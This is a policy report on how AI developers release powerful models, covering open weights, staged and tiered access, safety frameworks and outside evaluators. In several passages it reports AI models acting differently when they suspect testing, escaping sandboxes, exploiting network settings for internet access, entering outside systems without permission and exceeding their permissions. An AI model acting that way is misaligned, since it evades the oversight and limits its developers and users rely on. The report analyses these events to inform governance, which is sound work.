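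Three kinds of actor could get access to the system. Sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if they cannot get it. Opportunistic attackers would misuse it only if that were easy. Defenders are the many maintainers and organisations that protect software.

If the weights stay closed, sophisticated attackers and defenders each find a substitute after a random time, perhaps through theft, a foreign release, or a model trained on a hosted model's answers. Commey assumes that the chance of success per unit of time is constant. A group with rate *λ* then waits 1/*λ* years on average and has a substitute by time *t* with probability 1 − *e*^(−*λt*). Publishing the weights raises that probability to 1, an increase of *e*^(−*λt*), so a group that finds substitutes faster gains less from publication.

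In Commey's main example, *λ*, the rate at which a group finds substitutes, is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year of restriction, 61% of these attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50% of defenders. Publication would therefore raise access by 39 percentage points among the attackers and 50 among the defenders. Over the long run, a group's expected access under restriction is *λ*/[*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*)], where *ρ* is the rate at which later years count for less. This increases with *λ*, so restriction gives sophisticated attackers more access than defenders exactly when the attackers find substitutes faster.

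This does not prove that the laboratory should publish. If defenders find substitutes faster than attackers, publication adds more access for attackers. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, it adds about 3.7 times as much access for attackers as for defenders after a year. Publication can also help attackers more if the system is much more useful for attack than for defence. Opportunistic attackers hardly ever find a substitute on their own, so publication gives them almost the whole benefit of the system. They are the best reason to keep weights closed, but also a reason to include safeguards in an open release, because an amateur may give up where an expert would not.

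### The defenders' head start

Giving defenders the system first seems an obvious compromise, and companies have tried it, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But early access protects nobody until the defenders have finished using it, for example by fixing a flaw and getting customers to install the fix. They have to do this before attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public. If defenders finish at rate *μ*, attackers find a substitute at rate *λ*, and the window lasts *τ* years, the probability of success is

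*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) · (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

The first factor is the chance that defenders finish before attackers find a substitute. The second is the chance that at least one of the two groups does so before the window closes. If defenders need two years on average (*μ* = 0.5) and attackers three months (*λ* = 4), a one-year window gives defenders only an 11% chance of finishing in time. A longer window barely helps, because even an endless one would give them only a one-in-nine chance.

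For a rough but more realistic calculation based on the measured lags, suppose that attackers need four months on average (*λ* = 3) and that the window also lasts four months. Defenders who need a month on average would succeed 79% of the time, but those who need a year would succeed only 18% of the time. Doubling the window to eight months would raise the slower group's chance to 23%, while doubling their speed would raise it to 32%. Funding faster installation of fixes may therefore help more than a longer delay.

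Developers of open models can also offer a window before release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai spent two weeks on safety evaluation with vetted security partners before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. Under the same assumptions, two weeks would give even the fast defenders only a 35% chance.

### Which policy comes out best?

Commey gave each policy a score that combined its benefits, the harm from attacks, and a one-time penalty for weights that nobody can recall. In the main example, the defender-first window scored slightly higher than safeguarded open weights, and both scored clearly higher than controlled access. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, such as attackers' speed and the amount of opportunistic misuse. The table shows the share of combinations in which each policy scored highest.

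| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% |

Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6% of combinations, but that is not the probability that they are the best choice for a real model, because nobody knows how likely each combination is. The shares also depend on the ranges Commey chose to test. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones, where safeguarded open weights were best in 33.4%.

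In the test, the level of opportunistic misuse affected the result more than the speed of sophisticated attackers. Controlled access won 2.5% of the time when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and 38.2% when it was in the highest. It won 25.3% of the time when sophisticated attackers were slowest and 12.9% when they were fastest. A government deciding whether to restrict a model should therefore find out how many amateurs the model would turn into attackers, as well as whether a foreign state already has something similar.

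The model favors the open policies considerably by assuming that, in every combination but the most extreme, they bring larger everyday benefits than controlled access, from privacy, competition and local control. Commey calls this the model's most consequential structural assumption. When these benefits were in the lowest quarter of their range, controlled access won 31.5% of the time, compared with 6.5% in the highest quarter. The model also takes as an input how much harm a catastrophe would do, so someone who thinks open weights could contribute to an epidemic would choose a far larger number and might reach the opposite result.

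For hacking, the evidence supports keeping the weights of the most capable models closed for some months, as long as defenders use that time to install fixes. Developers can then publish the weights with little added risk, especially if a comparable open model has appeared by then. Defenders could do little in a few months to prepare for a biological attack. If a model would let amateurs carry one out, its developer should keep the weights closed for much longer, but this protects people only until another developer publishes a model that can do the same.

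## How do staged and tiered releases work?

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt at a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. When researchers gave it two sentences about unicorns in the Andes, it continued them as a fairly convincing news story. OpenAI feared people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, so it published a small version first.

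### GPT-2 in four steps

| Date in 2019 | Size of the version released |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

In February, before it had this timetable, OpenAI said only that it was withholding the larger model as an experiment and would discuss the decision again in six months. It began to call the plan a staged release in May, as Shevlane recounts in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*.

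Between the steps, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and worked with outside researchers. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so the last step made the text only slightly more credible. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, and it reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But OpenAI had little ability to see misuse once it had published the weights, and it could have responded only by cancelling the next step.

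Other people were building similar models in the meantime. Researchers in Seattle made Grover, a model of the same size that could write and detect fake news. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained his own version of GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI. In August two master's students at Brown University published a copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. Anyone could download it 11 weeks before OpenAI released the original.

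Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021 about GPT-2 and two later attempts to control how researchers share their work. He concluded that a staged release worked only if other laboratories also held back. This was very hard to arrange because the field had no central authority, each model was a small advance on published ones, and many groups could afford to train a model like GPT-2. He also found that OpenAI relied mostly on its own monitoring to learn about the risks. It chose to limit the model's spread when this conflicted with giving researchers access. Many researchers objected because they thought they were well placed to study the model.

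### Structured access

OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, through an API and did not release the weights. Shevlane calls this kind of arrangement structured access. Commey summarises it as hosting in which every use goes through the developer. It works like a library's rare-book room, where visitors can read a book under supervision but cannot take it home.

Shevlane sees two advantages in offering a model through an API instead of publishing it. The first is "risk disaggregation", or separating the dangerous uses of a model from the harmless ones. Any version of GPT-2 that OpenAI published was available to novelists and propagandists alike, whereas the GPT-3 API let OpenAI serve novelists and refuse propagandists. The second is iteration, meaning that the developer can change the rules as it learns how people use the model.

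Structured access also gives the developer more responsibility for a model's effects. A company that handles every request cannot disclaim those effects as easily as a scientist who publishes a model. Shevlane describes these controls but leaves open who should hold them. A government or an independent board could in principle decide who gets access, even if the company runs the model.

### Planning a stage

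Suppose a developer has a model that checks prescriptions for dangerous doses and wants to release it to pharmacies in stages. Before it starts, it should write down the following:

1. The first group. Twenty pharmacies might try the model and agree to report every mistake. They should resemble the pharmacies that will join later, so they should not all be large ones in cities.
2. What to measure. The developer could count the dangerous doses that the model misses and compare them with the number that pharmacists miss without it.
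3. The condition for widening. For example, the model must miss no dangerous dose in its first 30,000 checks.
4. The condition for withdrawal. This might be one death or two dangerous misses. The plan should also say how quickly the developer will switch the model off and what the pharmacists will do the next morning.
5. Who signs. A named person should answer for each decision, preferably someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch date. If the pharmacy regulator must sign too, the decision becomes partly collective.

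The developer should set the conditions in advance because a company that has promised its customers a launch will be tempted to read mixed results as good enough.

### What a small trial can miss

A small trial can reveal frequent faults. If a filter wrongly interrupts 5% of sessions, a trial of 1,000 sessions will produce about 50 interruptions, enough to estimate the rate to within about 1.4 percentage points.

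Rare harms are much harder to find. If a harm occurs with probability *p* in each use, and uses are independent, the chance that it never occurs in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose the prescription model misses a dangerous dose once in 10,000 checks. A trial of 1,000 checks has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of finding no errors. If pharmacies then ran a million checks a day, the model would miss about 100 dangerous doses daily.

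| Trial uses | Chance of seeing the harm at least once | Average number of harms in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 10 |

A model that causes no harm in 1,000 uses gives strong evidence only against harms more frequent than about 1 in 330 uses. Requiring 30,000 checks without a failure is much better. This would usually stop a model that fails once in 10,000 checks, but it would also stop a model ten times safer about 26% of the time.

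These figures assume that somebody notices every harm immediately. If pharmacists notice only half of the missed doses, a trial of 1,000 checks will reveal no failures about 95% of the time. If a trial runs 10,000 checks a day and a failure takes 30 days to come to light, about 30 more failures will happen before anyone knows of the first. A developer should therefore widen access more slowly when reports take longer to arrive.

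Some harms take longer to develop than a stage lasts. Pharmacists who rely on the model might gradually lose the habit of checking doses themselves, and a two-month trial would probably end before anyone noticed. The developer can reduce this problem by continuing to study the first 20 pharmacies after the others join. Those first pharmacies will have used the model longest, so they are likely to show a slow harm first.

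Other harms appear only at scale. If the model recommends the same substitute for an out-of-stock drug, 20 pharmacies will hardly affect the substitute's supply, but 20,000 could exhaust it within days. Scale also mattered when Anthropic let about 50 organisations use a model to search software for security flaws. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, faster than people could check, report and fix them. A trial with one organisation would have revealed the model's ability to find flaws but not the resulting backlog.

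Trials among honest users also reveal little about deliberate misuse, so developers need red-teaming as well. But laboratory tests are less reliable when models suspect that they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 suspected this more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict, which is a good reason to follow laboratory tests with a limited release.

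AI developers also tend to change the model between stages, as OpenAI did with each larger version of GPT-2. In tests that Anthropic designed to get its models to reach outside a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), Mythos 5 used outside files or passwords in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Although this was an improvement, such changes mean that months of experience with one version may be a poor guide to the next.

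### Who got what in 2026

Anthropic began its main staged release in April 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use a new model called Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain such software also got access. Anthropic chose the participants and offered them up to $100 million in credits. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, wrote that Anthropic had not released the model, meaning that the public could not use it. But the 50 or so organisations were the first group of a staged release.

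In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

Mythos 5 came a week later. Some press accounts confuse it with Mythos Preview, the April model, which Anthropic never planned to make generally available. Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview at less than half the price. Like the later 5.2 versions, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were one model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Glasswing members Mythos 5 without the hacking filters, and planned to give selected biologists a version that kept those filters but removed the biology and chemistry ones. This is a sensible way to design tiers, because someone developing a gene therapy doesn't need attack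 code.

Since October, security workers have been able to apply for one of three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists what each applicant must prove. For the lowest tier, individuals show a passport or similar document, describe their work, and may have to take a live selfie. For the middle tier, a small testing firm without the usual accreditations needs at least a year of business registration, two testers with recognised certificates, and evidence of recent work. Members of Project Glasswing moved to the highest tier.

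OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak, which it introduced in May 2026 and divided into two tiers in August. It recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders and offers Daybreak Red for authorised research into how attackers could exploit flaws.

| Tier | Who qualifies | What they get | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Security teams, volunteer maintainers, individual researchers | Help with analysing malware, responding to attacks and confirming flaws | Anthropic, usually within two days |
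| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations that test defences by attacking them, with up to 75 users each | Help with authorised break-ins and writing exploits | Anthropic, with a target of two weeks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test systems such as power grids, with up to 25 users each | Help with the most dangerous authorised tests | Anthropic, together with the US government |
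| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | General models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, with looser safeguards for defensive work | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved researchers and testers | Models trained for hacking, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber | OpenAI |

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that these tiers launched just after OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra, a more capable general model, because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in tests. OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations in September, with wider access to follow.

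In November, OpenAI staged a release within one tier, giving a few customers its newest model while the rest got the previous one. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that GPT-6 Cyber went first to a small number of approved customers because it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands. UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* adds that OpenAI made the older GPT-5.6-Cyber available to all Daybreak Red customers on the same day, and planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber to all of them within weeks.

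### Companies that choose their customers' rivals

Selective access gives AI companies power over competition in other industries. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that advantage in cybersecurity used to come mainly from talent, data and infrastructure, but now also comes from access to models. Two of Anthropic's first partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. A smaller competitor that first got access through the October programme would have started six months behind them.

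Starting with large companies made sense because their software runs on many computers, so each flaw they fix protects many people, and because Anthropic could vet 50 organisations much faster than 50,000. Its later criteria also leave less room for favouritism, since applicants can now see what evidence to bring. But Anthropic still judges that evidence. It can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, and a refused applicant's remedy is to reapply to Anthropic after seven days. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects of this kind. If that body also chose the participants, a security firm would not have to wonder whether a rival got access because it was a better customer of Anthropic.

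Small defenders are at a disadvantage even when nobody favours their competitors. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would probably need the most advanced tools. At the time, about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview. A clinic benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but Microsoft will not repair the booking system the clinic's former manager wrote. The clinic also cannot easily meet the requirements for the higher tiers, which include background checks and company-controlled devices.

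Anthropic's best answer is to give people the model's results without access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but cannot ask it for an attack on somebody else's code. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits to help secure open-source software. OpenAI likewise lets approved partners build its hacking models into products and services for others. The clinic could use such a service without passing any checks itself, but it would have to pay for it, and someone would still have to install the repairs.

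Foreign organisations depend on decisions made in the United States for access. Project Glasswing did extend beyond the country, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency received access. But if a Brazilian electricity company needs the highest tier to test its own grid, the US government will help review its application. American officials may know which applicants are fronts for hostile states. They may also have their own reasons to delay a foreign company, and Brazilian voters have no say in the decision.

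### Leaks from the first group

Attackers could steal access from any organisation that has it. If each organisation had a 1% chance per year of losing a login to an attacker, the chance of at least one loss would be about 40% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. The 1% is only an illustration, but the risk grows as the programme admits more organisations to be fairer to small defenders. Commey's model of a defenders' head start leaves out leaks from the chosen recipients, so it somewhat understates the risk.

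A stolen login does less lasting damage than stolen weights, because the company can switch it off once somebody notices the theft. Anthropic therefore logs most approved users' activity and requires them to replace certain access keys at least every seven days. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak accounts to use physical security keys since September, so a thief needs the key as well as the password.

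The results can leak too. Criminals can use a list of unrepaired browser flaws without access to the model that found them, and switching off an account does not retrieve the list. Anthropic waits until a fix exists before publishing the details of a flaw. For many of the flaws it found in April, it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets it prove later what it knew. Its partners also need to guard their lists. Repairing flaws quickly is the best protection against both leaks and attackers who find the same flaws themselves.

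### Dates and evidence

A staged release is of little use if the next stage begins on schedule regardless of what the previous one revealed. OpenAI released a larger version of GPT-2 roughly every three months. It had some evidence to support the final release, but part of that evidence was that it had seen no misuse, and it could see very little of what people did with their copies of the model.

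Anthropic's conditions for widening access to Mythos-class models were also vague. In April it said it first needed better safeguards. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for general access. On 9 June it announced that its safeguards were now robust enough and released Fable 5 to everyone.

People whom Anthropic paid to find weaknesses in its safeguards had spent more than 1,000 hours without discovering a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, though the British government's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic may have been right to launch, but it had not said in advance what results would be good enough, so outsiders could not tell whether it launched because of the test results or because the planned date had arrived.

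Developers can reply that waiting for perfect evidence is also dangerous. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Defenders who were still waiting for access by then would have lost their head start. Anthropic also planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before relying on them for Mythos-class models, which would provide some evidence without exposing anyone to the more dangerous models.

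This reply justifies setting a date for each decision, but the developer should still be free to decide not to expand the release. The maker of the prescription model could promise a review every two months and limit the model to the first 20 pharmacies until they had completed 30,000 checks. If each pharmacy checked 100 prescriptions a day, the checks would take 15 days.

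## How well do developers decide on their own?

Anthropic set the conditions for releasing Fable 5, paid people to test it, and judged the results itself. Developers have some strong claims to this role, but they earn money from a model only if they release it.

### What developers do well

A developer knows things about its model that are hard to pass on. An engineer who has watched a model cheat on programming exercises during training knows where to look for the same fault later, while an official who reads a summary may not think to ask about it. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* also points out that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete.

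Developers can also act faster than a government agency. On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a mistake in the company's network settings and got limited internet access. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A government agency would probably have had to hear about the incident from OpenAI before it could act.

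A developer also loses customers if its model fails them. If a coding assistant deletes a firm's records, the firm will probably switch to another assistant and warn others. This pressure works well for faults that customers notice, but it is much weaker when the harm falls on strangers. People who like a voice generator have little reason to give it up when a fraudster uses it on someone they have never met.

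### Why their judgement may slip

A finished model earns no sales revenue until its developer releases it, and safeguards cost money both before and after release. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August 2026 takes about 20% extra computing. A rival that skipped such monitoring could use that computing to build its next model.

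Rivalry can also change how much risk a company accepts. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) notes that Google announced it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google's own models had not become any safer in the meantime. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium risk", changed its written rules in April 2025 so that it could release one with "critical risk" if a rival had already released something similar.

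OpenAI's change is defensible, since a second dangerous model may add little risk. But if every company had such a rule, the least careful one would set the standard for the others.

Even an honest company can judge itself too favorably. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing a safety test by luck, and whenever it fails, the developer changes something unimportant and tests it again. With up to three attempts, the chance of a pass is 1 − 0.8^3, or 49%. Each retest seems reasonable to people who want to launch, but they would probably not retest a model that had passed.

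California's attorney general made a more serious accusation when he sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes his claim that the company's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The state still has to prove this.

### From test result to release

Most leading developers follow a safety framework, a set of rules they write for themselves on which capabilities require which tests and safeguards. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Frameworks usually set capability thresholds, levels of ability that require stronger safeguards.

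OpenAI has two overlapping frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach, while OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is meant to satisfy laws in California and the European Union. Together they lead to a decision roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI names the harms it wants to prevent. The newer framework covers severe ones, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in losses.
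2. It divides each danger into tiers. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the second of three tiers if it gives novices meaningful help with making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.
3. It tests the model against scores fixed in advance. Experts may then examine the model more closely, and the company makes an overall judgement. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.
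4. It adds safeguards. A model with "High" capability needs them before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.
5. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own safety leaders, recommends approval, more testing or stronger protection.
6. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation.

Comparing models with the tools of 2021 is a good idea because that baseline stays fixed as new models come out. OpenAI also promises not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* gives no figure for that level. It also lets OpenAI decide whether to consult outside experts.

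The managers who want to launch a model can therefore overrule the staff who advise against it. The board's Safety and Security Committee is above those managers and can delay a launch over safety concerns, as Peters reported for The Verge in 2024. The company's leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. Schuett and colleagues warn that many directors work part-time and rely on what management tells them, so a committee with the power to delay a launch may not learn of a reason to do so.

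Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, depends more on published reports. Since February 2026 it has required Risk Reports that estimate the risk from all the models Anthropic has deployed. The company also briefs its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body designed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. In April, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2023).

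| Company | Reviewing body | Its power over releases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee of the board | Can delay a launch |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Can request an outside review of a Risk Report, but this does not stop a release |
| DeepMind, as of 2023 | Institutional Review Committee | Played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins |

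A committee at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, oversaw the company's human rights policy. Schuett and colleagues cite AlphaFold as evidence that such a committee can matter in practice, though one scientific model is limited evidence.

### Promises and conduct

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the development and deployment of its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next danger level. The promise allowed exceptions, such as in an extreme emergency, and Anthropic dropped it when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it should. But any company is free to pause, and the original promise was valuable because it limited Anthropic's freedom to continue.

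One argument for the change was that a careful company that stops alone may fall behind careless ones. Another was that it had become hard to measure whether a model had crossed a threshold, which makes a promise to stop there hard to keep. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that month, it concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. However, it admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked.

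But being able to change its own rules is also convenient for a company. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It found that the delay posed minimal risk, and extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. Reporting such a small lapse was candid, and the longer interval may have improved the tests, but the company that broke the rule also judged the breach and loosened the rule.

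Anthropic made a more important change on 26 May 2026, when it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons 14 days before releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it did this to track the danger better, which may be true. An outside body with a say over the threshold could have reassured people that the launch did not influence the change.

Anthropic's conduct after February was better than its weaker promise might suggest. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that the six-week training delay it announced in November was not a response to any safety incident. The company's pause on general releases, meant to give it time to get better at detecting misuse, is more telling than the delay. Because misuse mostly harms outsiders, the pause is fairly good evidence that the company will sometimes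 give up revenue to protect people who are not its customers.

OpenAI's record is also mixed. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for hacking. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI disclosed this even though doing so could have hurt its sales. It then released Astra with stronger safeguards and limited access.

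This was consistent with OpenAI's framework, because the Critical label describes what a model can do before safeguards, not the risk that remains after them. A model that crosses even the highest threshold can therefore still be released, but on different terms. Whether Astra was safe enough depended on the safeguards, and OpenAI's own managers made the final decision on those.

OpenAI had also begun to rewrite its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups. OpenAI applied its highest threshold for the first time within weeks of dissolving the team, though the new arrangement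 could turn out to be just as good.

Later in September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. This was real restraint, but not a very hard test, because customers do not want a model that accesses systems they never told it to use. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to hold the model back as well as a safety reason. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and that harmed only people who don't use it.

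OpenAI says that its September training halt put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Outsiders cannot easily check how large that disadvantage was. But a company that halts training alone will find each halt harder to justify to its investors, which is one reason OpenAI now wants shared standards.

### Harm before release

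During tests in 2026, AI models from several companies got into outside systems without permission and caused harm. An authority with power only over releases could have kept those models off the market, but it could not have prevented this harm, which happened during development.

Employees may also give a model more freedom than customers would. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's staff can give models used internally access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that OpenAI has released, but it covers internal use only in some cases, for risks from models that evade oversight.

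The obvious remedy is to add decision points before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and external release. The company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, goes further. It calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make safety cases that rigorous for AI.

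Suppose a developer plans a three-month training run. It could require a safety case before the run starts, each month during the run, and before employees use the finished model. If the model began to break out of its test environment in the second month, the next review could stop the training. A regulator who first saw the model at release would learn about the problem at least a month later. However, as long as the developer approves its own safety cases, these earlier decisions have the same weakness as its decisions about release.

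### Ethics boards

Schuett and colleagues suggest that a company could appoint an ethics board to review releases, commission outside tests and, if the company gives it the power, veto or delay a launch. Without that power, the board can only advise. Companies can bind themselves in this way. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions, though about content on Facebook and Instagram rather than AI models.

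Advisory boards have sometimes failed quickly. Google shut down an external council one week after announcing it, after protests about some of its members. Axon, which makes police equipment, announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board, and nine of the 11 members resigned. They could do little beyond embarrassing the company by leaving. Schuett and colleagues also warn that a board can make things worse if other teams rely on it and check risks less thoroughly themselves.

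### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work within a company and use its internal systems. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a testing organisation, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed.

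Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, but the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations in November gave them much less. thezvi collects the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture |
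| METR, at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with restrictions on which employees it can talk to |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, and no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
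| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These evaluators can only report their findings, not stop a release, and their reports may come too late to affect a particular model. If OpenAI released a model two months into Apollo's four-month study, the final findings could influence only OpenAI's later decisions. None of the four studies at OpenAI checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

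Critics also doubt the evaluators' independence, because the companies choose them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine. But an evaluator without shares may still want the company to invite it back. Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can choose which employees some evaluators speak to. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired complained that the arrangement made it easy for the company to hide things.

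OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. According to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR article reposted by HeadTopics, OpenAI also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on its approved list.

The reports may still be useful, because the evaluators can describe what they were not allowed to see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right essential to its agreement. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo may be unable to publish the information but can report the refusal. Readers will then know where to be suspicious, even if they don't know what happened.

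### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on frontier models. Each company promised to set up internal controls and a team to check that they work, to use an independent external auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent board committee oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but National Law Review notes that it carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method.

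CNA reported that the companies agreed to deadlines at a meeting with officials on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for setting up the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they will aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

The auditor can report a fault but cannot stop a release. The board committee could be stronger because directors can overrule managers. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the committee must ensure that the company fixes any problems found. But the accord does not require the company to withhold a model until it has fixed them, and it would impose no penalty if the company released a model despite a serious fault found by an auditor.

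## What happened when the US government controlled releases in 2026?

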